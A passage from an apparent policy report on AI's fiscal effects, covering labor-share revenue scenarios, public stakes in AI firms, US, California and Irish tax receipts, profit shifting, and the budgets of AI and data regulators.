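| 10 percent growth, same labor share | $110 | $26.40 | 24.0 percent | $8.40 |
| 10 percent growth, labor share of 50 percent | $110 | $24.75 | 22.5 percent | $6.75 |
| The same, with $2 to support displaced workers | $110 | $24.75 | 22.5 percent | $4.75 |
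| No growth, labor share of 50 percent | $100 | $22.50 | 22.5 percent | $4.50 |
| AI at cost: wages fall by $10 and profits stay the same | $90 | $21.00 | 23.3 percent | $3.00 |

If AI lowers labor's share of income from 60 to 50 percent, the economy has to grow by 6.7 percent to keep revenue at $24. With 10 percent growth, revenue rises in dollars but falls as a share of output. If the government also spends $2 on displaced workers, agencies have about a fifth less than at the start, despite the higher revenue.

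A small fall in revenue can cause a much larger percentage cut in agency funding. In the example with no growth, revenue falls by 6 percent, but the money left for everything else, including agencies, falls by 25 percent. The example leaves out borrowing, which can protect agencies for a while but raises interest payments later.

In Ieong and colleagues' scenarios for an average OECD country, revenue stays flat or falls. The researchers assume that much of the profit from AI goes to companies based abroad, which is reasonable for most OECD members but much less so for the United States, home to most frontier AI companies. They expect results to vary considerably between countries, and warn that governments that wait for proof of mass job displacement may face drastic choices such as austerity or default.

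### Public ownership of AI companies

A government can also share in AI companies' profits by owning part of them. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a kind of insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little but the government still collects tax on wages. If AI replaces much of the workforce, labor tax revenue shrinks but the shares should become more valuable.

Dynan and colleagues add that public ownership is harder to avoid or reverse than a tax. A company can move intellectual property abroad to reduce its taxes and earn more for its shareholders, but those shareholders would then include the public. Congress can change a tax rate by a narrow majority, whereas selling a public stake would face larger legal and political obstacles.

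The government would first have to acquire the shares. Borrowing to buy them would make money only if they earned more than the interest on the debt. The government could avoid borrowing by having companies pay a tax in shares, but taxing only AI companies would require defining "AI company". Waiting until companies are listed on a stock exchange could mean missing much of their growth, while buying earlier would expose the public to more failures. The government could hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or put them in individual accounts for citizens.

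Government ownership of AI developers would create a conflict of interest in overseeing them. A government that owned 5 percent of a developer would lose money whenever its regulator delayed one of the company's models. A fund that held shares in many companies and had no say in running them would reduce this conflict but not remove it. The income might also never reach the regulator. A $2.5 billion stake that returned 4 percent a year would bring in $100 million, but Congress would still have to decide whether to spend it on oversight.

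### What is left for agencies

US agencies could face tighter budgets even if AI does not reduce federal revenue. The table combines projections from CBO (2026) with CBO figures summarized by the House Budget Committee (2026). Total revenue for 2036 and revenue after interest are calculated from those figures.

| | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $5.6 trillion | About $8.2 trillion |
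| Revenue, percent of GDP | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| Interest, percent of revenue | 19 | 26 |
| Revenue after interest, percent of GDP | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| Discretionary spending | $1.9 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Discretionary spending, percent of GDP | 5.9 | 4.8 |

Revenue grows by almost half, in line with GDP, but discretionary spending grows by only about 16 percent, less than prices would rise at 2 percent inflation. By 2038 interest will cost more than all discretionary programs together, including defense, according to a later summary by the House Budget Committee (2026).

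Faster growth would ease this pressure but not remove it. Reason (2026) estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise revenue by $834 billion in 2036, about a fifth of a projected $4.4 trillion deficit. That deficit projection is larger than CBO's because it assumes that current policies continue. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that an exceptional productivity boom could reduce the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but several effects specific to AI, including longer lives, could offset more than half of that reduction. Even the full reduction would not eliminate the deficit, which CBO expects to be 6.7 percent of GDP that year.

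Some of the extra revenue would go to pensions and health care automatically. Social Security benefits for new retirees rise with wages, and advances in medicine can increase health spending. Boccia (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes slowing the growth of these programs instead of taxing AI more. That might leave more money for agencies, though Congress has avoided large changes to the programs for decades because so many voters depend on them.

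Dynan and colleagues project lower debt mostly because spending falls relative to GDP. In their first scenario, debt in 2056 is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's projection. Lower spending on programs accounts for 30 of those points and higher revenue for only 2. Discretionary programs, which took 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025, would get only 4.5 percent by 2056, or 4.0 percent under an assumption that CBO has used for faster growth. If the economy doubled in size over that period, 4.5 percent would still pay for nearly 50 percent more than in 2025 after inflation, though agencies would have to hire in an economy twice as large.

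Dynan and colleagues doubt that the projected squeeze on discretionary spending is realistic, because defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades and other discretionary spending has shown none for six. To protect agencies from the squeeze, Congress would have to borrow more or raise taxes. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* estimates that debt would reach 211 percent of GDP by 2056, instead of 175 percent, if Congress maintained government services and made temporary tax cuts permanent. Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI will affect taxes and spending.

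More inequality could also make specialists more expensive to hire. In Dynan and colleagues' second scenario, the richest fifth receive all of the extra 16 percent of GDP. If they previously earned half of all income, their income would rise by about 32 percent. Many of the researchers an AI regulator needs are in that group, so their pay could grow much faster than the regulator's budget.

If CAISI received the $28 million that the White House requested and kept the same share of discretionary spending until 2036, it would have about $32 million that year. If specialists' pay and its other costs rose by 4 percent a year, the same work would cost about $41 million, and CAISI would have to cut roughly a fifth of it. Congress could close the $9 million gap with 0.0004 percent of that year's discretionary spending, but many other agencies would ask for similar increases.

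## US and California tax receipts during the AI boom

The US federal government collected a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, 3 percent more than the year before, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Revenue from taxes on work has kept growing, but corporate tax receipts have fallen despite heavy investment by AI companies and their suppliers. The main cause is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct their investments sooner. California has gained more visibly from the boom because its income tax applies to the shares that technology companies give their employees.

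### Two measures of the labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of output in private business outside farming at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. In a Cato Institute article, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) disputes the claim that labor is losing to capital. He finds that labor's share of net income rose slowly until the early 2000s, has declined modestly since, and is now close to its historical average of 69 percent.

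Both figures can be right because net income leaves out certain taxes and depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Chips and software lose value within a few years, so depreciation takes up a larger share of output as companies buy more of them. Labor's share of output can then fall while its share of net income stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
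| Output | $100 | $100 |
| Depreciation | $15 | $18 |
| Taxes on production | $7 | $7 |
| Net income | $78 | $75 |
| Pay | $54 | $52 |
| Labor share of output | 54 percent | 52 percent |
| Labor share of net income | 69 percent | 69 percent |

Michel's measure is better for judging whether workers or owners are gaining, because depreciation is not income that anyone can spend. The share of total output is more useful for judging tax revenue. In the example, the state loses $2 of taxable pay and gains no taxable profit, since companies can deduct depreciation.

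Michel accepts that the future could be different, but he points out that wages can rise even while capital's share of income grows. Labor tax revenue would still grow more slowly than the economy in that case.

Official forecasts assume no shift in income from labor to capital. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts wages and salaries at 42.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and about 42 percent every year until 2036. Domestic corporate profits fall from 11.3 to 10.0 percent of GDP over the same period. The wage figure is lower than the labor shares above partly because it excludes benefits such as employer-paid health insurance.

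Stock pay complicates all these measures. When an AI researcher is paid $1 million in shares, tax authorities and statisticians both count it as wages. The labor share could therefore remain stable while income shifts toward a small number of employees whose pay depends on share prices.

### Federal receipts in fiscal 2025 and 2026

The table combines final figures for 2025 from CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) with estimates for October 2025 to May 2026 from CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars. The totals also include tariffs and smaller sources.

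| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | 2025, percent of GDP | First eight months of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,426 | 2,656 | 8.8 | 1,910 |
| Payroll taxes | 1,709 | 1,748 | 5.8 | 1,227 |
| Corporate income taxes | 530 | 452 | 1.5 | 210 |
| Total | 4,918 | 5,235 | 17.3 | About 3,700 |

Corporate receipts fell by $78 billion in fiscal 2025, partly because postponed deadlines had moved about $35 billion of payments into the start of fiscal 2024. Without those payments, the drop would have been about $43 billion.

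The decline then accelerated. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, corporate receipts were 30 percent below the $298 billion collected in the same period a year earlier. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) attributes the decline to the larger investment deductions, which outweighed underlying growth. By June the gap had stopped widening and stood at $86 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

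In the first four months of fiscal 2026, the income and payroll taxes that employers withhold from pay grew by 4 percent, to $1,222 billion. Other payments by individuals, net of refunds, grew by 42 percent, to $280 billion, and accounted for about two thirds of the combined increase. These payments come largely from investors and business owners, so a rising stock market probably contributed to the growth. But some were late payments for 2025 from taxpayers whose deadlines the government had postponed.

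Withholding was stronger later in the year, reaching $286 billion in May, up from $247 billion a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *US refunds $22 billion tariffs, offsetting customs revenue* (2026). Corporate receipts that month were 67 percent lower.

Total revenue nevertheless grew more slowly than the economy in fiscal 2026. The Treasury put the $1.99 trillion deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP, which implies that GDP was about $32 trillion and revenue was a little under 17 percent of GDP. Revenue fell about $200 billion short of CBO's projection. Tariff refunds, which are unrelated to AI, are large enough to explain most of that shortfall, since the government refunded $145 billion after losing a Supreme Court case.

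Fiscal 2027 began with another weak month. October's revenue was $36 billion lower than a year earlier (Rainey, 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*). But October 2025 had been a strong month for both income taxes and tariffs.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The new deductions apply to tractors as well as servers, and hiring, inflation and tariffs all affect receipts. The growth in withholding shows that AI had not yet reduced the country's total taxable pay by spring 2026, but it is weak evidence of what will happen once AI systems can do many more jobs. A clearer sign that income was shifting away from wages would be withholding that grew more slowly than GDP for several years without a tax cut to explain it.

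Doubling CAISSI's $10 million budget would have used 0.006 percent of the $169 billion increase in federal revenue in fiscal 2026.

### How write-offs and past losses reduce a company's tax

US companies pay 21 percent federal tax on their profit after deductions. The 2025 law permanently lets them deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, which is called expensing. It also restored expensing for research done in the United States. Since 2022, companies had been required to spread those deductions over five years. They must still spread deductions for most buildings other than factories over decades.

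A company can also deduct its losses from later profits. Losses since 2018 never expire, but they can offset no more than 80 percent of taxable income in any year.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year before equipment costs. In the first year it spends $5 billion on servers that last five years, and it buys no more equipment after that.

| Tax treatment | Taxable income, first year | Tax, first year | Tax over five years |
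|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of servers spread over five years | $9 billion | $1.89 billion | $9.45 billion |
| Immediate write-off | $5 billion | $1.05 billion | $9.45 billion |
| Immediate write-off and $8 billion of past losses | $1 billion | $0.21 billion | $7.77 billion |

The write-off delays tax but does not reduce the total. The company uses the whole deduction in the first year, so it pays more in the next four. But if it buys more servers every year, each new deduction postpones more tax, and its payments stay low as long as its investment keeps growing. Federal corporate receipts should therefore recover when data center construction slows, provided the data centers turn out to be profitable.

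Deducting the company's $8 billion in past losses reduces the total tax by $1.68 billion. The deduction is less generous than it looks, because without it the company would pay tax on more than it had earned over its life.

### Anthropic's losses and leases

In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single later quarter. Its operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026).

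*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion. If all of that were taxable profit, the tax would normally be $819 million. If the company could deduct its 2025 loss, the deduction would offset 80 percent of the profit, reducing the tax to about $164 million and leaving roughly $4.9 billion of the loss for later years. The actual bill will differ, because cash flow is not taxable profit and the tax rules for research and stock pay differ from the accounting rules.

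The filing also reports a much larger loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record the notes' increase in value as a loss. Companies generally cannot deduct this kind of loss. Anthropic could use up its 2025 operating loss within a year or two of strong profits, though a reader who saw only the $80 billion might think it would owe no tax for a decade.

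Much of the tax benefit of AI investment goes to the companies that lease equipment to AI developers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A tenant normally deducts rent over the life of the lease, while the owner of the equipment takes the immediate write-off. The rent is taxable income for the owner, so the government may eventually collect much of the tax on Anthropic's business from the companies that supply its computers.

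### Machines and employees

Critics say that expensing favors machines over people. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026), a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, compares a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. The company deducts the full cost of the machine immediately, but deducts the employee's pay over the ten years.

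At a 21 percent tax rate, the machine saves the company $105,000 in tax immediately. The ten yearly tax savings on the salary also total $105,000, but at 5 percent interest they are worth only about $85,000 at the start. The machine's tax advantage is therefore about $20,000, or 4 percent of its price.

Michel replies that expensing treats machines and wages equally, because companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them. This is correct if the company pays cash for the machine, since it then pays and deducts the price at the same time. His argument is less convincing if the company borrows the money, as Wamhoff and colleagues suggest it might. The company then deducts the full price years before it repays the loan, and can usually deduct the interest too. Congress could remove most of this advantage by limiting interest deductions, without ending expensing.

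Michel also cites an estimate that the overall tax on investment income averages roughly 25 to 35 percent, close to the tax on labor income. If so, a shift from wages to profits would cost the government little revenue. One reason for caution is that corporate tax receipts in fiscal 2025 were only about 13 percent of domestic corporate profits. Some of those profits belong to companies whose owners pay the tax themselves, and shareholders' own taxes add to the total. But gains on shares held until death permanently escape income tax because, as Wamhoff and colleagues note, the tax code ignores them when heirs inherit the shares.

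### California's income tax

California collects tax from the AI boom earlier than the federal government collects corporate tax from it, because the state relies heavily on personal income tax. Employees owe income tax when they receive shares as pay, even if their employer has never made a profit. California also taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 percent, whereas the federal government taxes long-term gains at lower rates than wages.

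If employees in the top bracket receive $100 million in shares, they owe California about $13 million and the federal government about $37 million. Their employer can deduct the $100 million, which saves it up to $21 million in federal tax. An employer with no taxable profit carries the deduction forward as a loss, so the government collects the employees' tax now and loses some corporate tax later.

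California also has stricter corporate tax rules than the federal government. It does not allow the federal write-off for equipment, and for 2024 through 2026 it has suspended deductions for past losses for companies with income of $1 million or more. Low corporate tax during an investment boom is therefore partly a policy choice that a legislature can reverse.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office has estimated that stock pay at a handful of large technology companies accounts for about a tenth of the income tax that employers withhold in the state. In November 2025, it reported that revenue was beating expectations because enthusiasm about AI had raised share prices and tech workers' pay. In January 2026, the governor's budget raised the three-year revenue forecast by about $42 billion.

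The office still expected a deficit of nearly $18 billion for 2026–27, growing to about $35 billion a year after that. The state constitution directs much of any windfall to schools, reserves and debt, so little of it was available for other programs. The governor expected a deficit of only about $3 billion. The office objected that his forecast did not account for a fall in the stock market, which it thought might be overheated.

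California's income tax receipts fell from about $45 billion to $33 billion in one year after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. If a state paid for AI inspectors out of a similar windfall from the AI boom, it might have to dismiss them when receipts fell, just when struggling AI companies had the most reason to cut corners on safety. The state could avoid this by saving several years of the inspectors' budget while receipts were high.

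Wealthy taxpayers can also leave. California can tax stock pay for work done in the state, but a founder who moves to Nevada before selling shares generally owes California nothing on the gain. Ireland similarly depends on a few large companies, though mainly through corporate tax.

### The Internal Revenue Service's capacity to collect

Hiring more auditors could not recover the taxes that companies avoid through expensing, because those deductions are legal. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needs auditors to examine disputed claims about matters such as what counts as research or how much profit belongs in another country. AI companies will probably make many such claims, since their main assets are software and data, which are hard to value and easy to assign to a foreign subsidiary.

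The IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, going from roughly 102,000 employees to 76,000. By March, it had lost 31 percent of its revenue agents, who audit companies and other complicated taxpayers, according to a Treasury inspector general. A year earlier, the IRS had planned to audit 22.6 percent of companies with assets above $250 million for tax year 2026, up from 8.8 percent for 2019. It would be very hard to nearly triple the audit rate with so many fewer agents.

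The White House now wants to cut the IRS's budget by another $1.4 billion in fiscal 2027, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*. It says better technology will streamline the agency's work. Software may well help choose which returns to audit, but the IRS still needs people to dispute the value of patents with multinationals' lawyers.

Cuts to enforcement usually cost more than they save. CBO estimated in 2024 that taking $20 billion from the IRS would reduce revenue by $44 billion over ten years. At that ratio, a $1.4 billion cut entirely to enforcement would reduce revenue by about $3 billion. Yale's Budget Lab estimated in 2025 that halving the agency's staff would cost about $400 billion over a decade, or as much as $2.4 trillion if more people cheated because they no longer feared an audit. The range is wide because nobody knows how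 strongly taxpayers would react.

The loss of IRS revenue agents in 2025 will take years to show its full effect on large companies. In 2023 the IRS told Microsoft it owed $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, mostly over how the company had divided profits between countries, and Microsoft contested the claim. If audits of AI companies take as long, their returns for 2026 could still be in dispute in the late 2030s.

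## Ireland and the shifting of profits to low-tax countries

Profit shifting lets a multinational pay tax in one country on money its customers spent in another. Ireland, one of the main beneficiaries, collected almost €33 billion in corporation tax in 2025, more than a thousand times the budget of its data protection regulator. Three corporate groups paid about 43 percent of that tax. Several leading AI developers sell to Europe through Dublin, but OpenAI kept very little profit there in 2024.

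### How a royalty moves profit

Suppose a US company develops an AI model and sells it in France through a French subsidiary. Before anyone knows what the model will earn, the US company sells the non-US rights to an Irish subsidiary at a low price. The Irish subsidiary then charges the French one a royalty for using the model. The French subsidiary deducts the royalty as a business cost, so most of its profit moves to Ireland.

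In the table, the French subsidiary has sales of €100 million, local costs of €30 million and, in two cases, a royalty of €65 million. France taxes profit at 25 percent and Ireland taxes large groups at 15 percent. The last column is for the case where the US parent kept the rights and pays about 14 percent, the US rate on income that American companies earn from foreign customers using property they hold in the United States.

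| | No royalty | Royalty to Ireland | Royalty to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in France | €70 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| French tax | €17.5 million | €1.25 million | €1.25 million |
| Tax on the royalty | €0 | €9.75 million | €9.1 million |
| Total tax | €17.5 million | €11 million | €10.35 million |

France loses €16.25 million whether the royalty goes to Ireland or the United States. Its claim to that money is weaker if the royalty goes to the United States, because Americans built the model and some of the profit belongs where they work. The Irish subsidiary may have contributed little beyond signing a contract.

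Tax rules require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. An auditor can check the price of steel against what unrelated companies pay for it, but the rights to a frontier model are harder to price because no two models are alike and developers rarely sell all the foreign rights to one. Disputes over such prices can therefore last for decades, and Microsoft's dispute with the IRS may last that long.

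### Profits per dollar of wages

Companies can move a patent more easily than a workforce, so very high profits relative to wages suggest that the profits came from another country. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman used this idea in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2022) to estimate profit shifting worldwide. Local companies typically earned 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they paid in wages, while foreign-owned companies in Ireland earned about $8.

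The researchers assumed that foreign companies would normally make as much profit per dollar of wages as local ones, and counted anything above that as shifted. For example, if foreign companies in a low-tax country pay $1 billion in wages and make $8 billion in profit, while local companies make 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, the researchers would count $7.6 billion as shifted. They then used data on royalties, interest and other payments between countries to estimate where that profit came from.

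The EU Tax Observatory's *The missing profits of nations*, a summary of the research, notes that multinationals are less profitable than local companies in countries that are not tax havens, which suggests that they are not simply better businesses. Local companies are about equally profitable in havens and elsewhere, so havens do not seem to be better places to do business. The method could still overstate profit shifting in Ireland, where drug factories with expensive equipment may earn a lot per worker.

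Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that multinationals shift 36 percent of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens. US companies shift twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings. In *Global Profit Shifting 1975-2019*, Wier and Zucman found that the share stayed at around 37 percent in later years, but the resulting tax loss rose from 9 to 10 percent of global corporate tax revenue.

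Corporate tax supplies about 12 percent of tax revenue in the average OECD country, so losing a tenth of corporate tax would reduce total tax revenue by roughly 1.2 percent. For the hypothetical country with a GDP of $1 trillion, that is about $4 billion a year, or forty times the cost of a $100 million AI regulator.

Forstater (2018) argues that corporate tax from foreign companies matters less to public budgets than people in the debate suggest. In France it came to about $130 per person, less than three days of public spending, which is a good reason not to expect a crackdown on profit shifting to keep a welfare state solvent. AI could still make profit shifting a larger problem by turning wages into profits, which are easier to move abroad.

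The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected in 2018 that the research confused tax evasion with ordinary competition between countries. European countries lost only 3 percent of their corporate tax revenue to traditional havens such as Bermuda, and most of their losses were to other European countries, including Ireland. The distinction doesn't change how much revenue France loses, but it does affect the remedy, because Ireland sets its tax rate legally and can veto EU tax laws.

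### The double-counting dispute

Some estimates of profit shifting count the same profit more than once. Suppose an Irish company earns €100 million and pays it as a dividend to its Dutch parent company. Adding up the two companies' reported income gives €200 million in low-tax countries, although the group earned only €100 million.

Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, showed that researchers had made this mistake with US government data on companies' foreign affiliates, and concluded that influential estimates were too high. *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that earlier estimates of the worldwide revenue loss ranged from $80 billion to $280 billion a year.

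The criticism is strongest against studies that relied on that data alone. Tørsløv and colleagues' main comparison is less affected because it uses profit from an affiliate's own operations, which excludes dividends from other companies. Later researchers have also tried to correct the error. The Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) uses multinationals' country-by-country reports of their profits, taxes and employees, and adjusts the earlier years for double-counted dividends. The true loss may well be smaller than the first estimates, but it would still matter to a regulator's budget unless it were very small.

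### Intellectual property returning to the United States

In 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and introduced an even lower rate on income from foreign customers. Google and Facebook then moved the foreign rights to their intellectual property from low-tax countries to the United States. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (2026) finds that the share of profits US companies booked abroad fell by a few percentage points after the reform, mainly because a small number of large companies moved intellectual property. About half of the profits US companies still booked abroad stayed in tax havens.

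The study's data end in 2019 or 2020, before the AI boom and the global minimum tax. At today's rates, an American company in the royalty example would save €650,000 by keeping its rights at home instead of in Ireland. That saving is probably too small to persuade a company to reorganize, but it gives a young AI developer little reason to move its models to Dublin.

Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinationals moved intellectual property there. Most Irish workers would not have noticed a boom. The move helped bring in the tax revenue that the country now depends on, and companies could reverse it with a few decisions.

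### Ireland's record receipts

Ireland's corporation tax receipts rose by 17 percent in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). They made up nearly a quarter of the €137 billion in total tax revenue reported in The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). In September 2026 the Department of Finance said corporation tax receipts for the year would beat its €35.3 billion forecast by "a wide margin" (The Irish Times' *Ireland's corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026)).

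November is the most important month for Irish corporation tax. The government collected a record €10.8 billion in November 2026, about 8 percent more than a year earlier, helped by strong technology earnings and the new top-up tax. The top-up tax should bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

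A very small number of companies pay most of Ireland's corporation tax. Three groups paid €5.2 billion in 2021, about a third of the total (Sherlock, *Just three firms account for third of corporation tax receipts*). By 2024 they paid around €13 billion, or 46 percent (Irish Examiner, *Ireland exposed as 46% of corporation tax comes from three firms*). The government does not name them, but they are probably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly. In 2025 the top three's share fell to 43 percent, but they still paid roughly €14 billion, or about €2,600 per person in Ireland.

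### The Apple judgment

Ireland also received about €14 billion from Apple, which its government had resisted collecting for eight years. Two Apple subsidiaries registered in Ireland recorded the profit from most of the company's sales outside the Americas. Irish tax rulings from 1991 and 2007 let them assign most of that profit to "head offices" that had no employees or premises and paid no tax anywhere. The European Commission calculated that one subsidiary's tax rate on its European profits had fallen to 0.005 percent by 2014, or €50 for every €1 million.

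In 2016 the Commission ruled that this was illegal state aid, a subsidy that gives one company an unfair advantage, and told Ireland to recover the unpaid tax. Ireland and Apple appealed. The EU's General Court sided with them in 2020, but the Court of Justice overruled it on September 10, 2024.

These one-time payments made Irish finances look even stronger than they were. According to the Government of Ireland's *Tax revenues continue to perform well in November*, the payments were the main reason that tax revenue in November 2024 was €7.2 billion higher than a year earlier. They added another €1.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025 (Government of Ireland's *Stable tax growth in Q3, continued spending on infrastructure and public services*).

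### What happens if the windfall ends

The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, separates ordinary corporation tax from "excess" receipts that activity in the Irish economy cannot explain. Its *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* shows how much the budget depends on the excess. Amounts are in billions of euros, and the figures for 2026 onward are forecasts.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
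|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget surplus | 11.2 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Excess corporation tax | 18.4 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 26.7 |
| Balance without the excess | -7.2 | -11.3 | -16.8 | -20.9 |

Turner (2026) reports in *Fiscal warning* that in December the council put the 2026 deficit without excess receipts at almost €11 billion. The council used a Department of Finance estimate of €18.8 billion for the excess, which implies a surplus of about €8 billion when the excess is included. If half the excess disappeared, the government would lose €9.4 billion and the surplus would become a deficit.

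The council's chairman, Seamus Coffey, said the government was "building higher on a narrower base". Spending, net of tax changes, has grown by almost 10 percent a year since 2022, and much of it is permanent. A mild downturn, the loss of half the excess and continued spending growth could together put the national debt on an unsustainable path.

Ireland saves some of the money, but less than it may seem. In February, a council economist said the government's plans would save only €1 of every €8 in corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. The government intends to put €71 billion into savings funds over those years but forecasts surpluses of just under €28 billion. It would have to cover the other €43 billion by borrowing or using cash it already holds.

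The Department of Finance shares the council's concern and warned in December 2025 against basing permanent commitments on these receipts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Offshoring Risks to Corporate Tax Receipts* (2025). Regulators' salaries are a permanent commitment, but the government could protect them cheaply. Investing €1 billion of one year's excess at 3 percent would return €30 million a year, enough to fund a regulator the size of Ireland's data protection authority.

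### Where AI developers book their European sales

The Currency reports that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary began providing OpenAI's services directly to EU users on February 15, 2024. But OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 show that it acts as an agent in customer contracts, so it does not count the full price customers pay as its revenue. Instead, its US parent covers its costs and adds a margin, known as a "cost-plus" arrangement.

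If the Irish company spent €10 million and received a 5 percent margin on those costs, it would earn €500,000 in profit whether Europeans spent €100 million or €10 billion on ChatGPT. Its actual accumulated profit at the end of 2024 was €441,962, most of it from that year. Other companies and customers then owed it €127.6 million, and it owed others €128.5 million. This suggests that far more money passes through the company than it keeps as profit.

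The rest of the revenue apparently goes to the United States, where OpenAI has no overall profit to tax. Its operating loss grew to $20.92 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. OpenAI could later sell its foreign rights to an Irish subsidiary, but the rights are now extremely valuable, so the parent would have to report a large gain on the sale. Past losses could offset much of that gain.

Anthropic has also had its European headquarters in Dublin since 2024 and expects to employ nearly 300 people there, RTÉ reports. Its annualized revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew elevenfold in a year, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). Its commercial terms have named an Irish company as the seller to businesses in the EU, Britain and Switzerland. That does not show where the profit ends up, since OpenAI's customers also sign contracts with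 an Irish company.

Google and Microsoft sell cloud services, including AI, to European businesses through Irish subsidiaries. Both companies are highly profitable, so they are a more likely source of Irish tax on AI today than OpenAI or Anthropic. Other European countries can still collect value-added tax when their residents subscribe to a chatbot, wherever the seller books its profit. But businesses can usually reclaim that tax, so it does not make up for the revenue a government loses when a company replaces an employee with an imported AI service.

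### The budgets of Ireland's regulators

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads EU supervision of how many technology companies handle personal data, because those companies have their EU base in Dublin. In 2024 it had a budget of about €28 million and about 250 staff, up from less than €2 million and about 30 staff ten years earlier. EU law gave the commission much more work in 2018, so windfall tax revenue does not fully explain the growth, but Ireland could easily afford the larger budget.

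The commission's 2024 budget equals about €200 per million euros of Ireland's 2025 tax revenue, almost four times AISI's share of British revenue. But the commission supervises Meta, Google, TikTok and many others on behalf of about 450 million people, so it is better to compare its budget with its workload. The budget comes to about 6 cents per person. Adding the excess corporation tax that Ireland receives in a single day, about €52 million, would nearly triple it.

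Ireland's AI Act authorities are much newer. In February 2026 the government published the outline of a law to create an AI Office of Ireland, which would coordinate the 15 existing bodies that enforce the Act. The same 40-person team that would cost Germany or Bulgaria €4 million a year would cost Ireland less than it collects in excess corporation tax in two hours. Even so, the team would have to compete for attention with much larger claims, such as the health service, which the Fiscal Advisory Council estimates is about €900 million short for 2027.

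### Dependence and enforcement

The Apple case is the clearest evidence that Ireland has put its relationship with a large company ahead of collecting money from it. The government said it had given Apple no special treatment and was defending its right to set its own taxes. It also had an obvious interest in showing other multinationals that they could rely on Irish tax rulings. But the case concerned tax, and the Data Protection Commission decides independently of the finance ministry.

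The commission's record gives critics some support. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, between €30 million and €50 million. Other European regulators objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In July 2022 the commission proposed to stop Meta from sending Europeans' data to the United States but not to fine it. A board of European regulators insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion in May 2023. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Facebook lobbyist as one of the three data protection commissioners.

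More recent cases suggest otherwise. The commission fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and other European regulators did not object to either draft decision. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, probably one of Ireland's three largest taxpayers. In 2024 the commission also went to court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its Grok AI model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using the data.

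The early leniency could also have come from legal caution or inexperience, since the commission was small and the law was new. Proving that tax dependence caused it would take evidence that ministers intervened, or that the commission treated large taxpayers more mildly than other companies for similar violations, and no such evidence has emerged. Influence over appointments and budgets is more plausible than interference in single cases, and harder for outsiders to detect.

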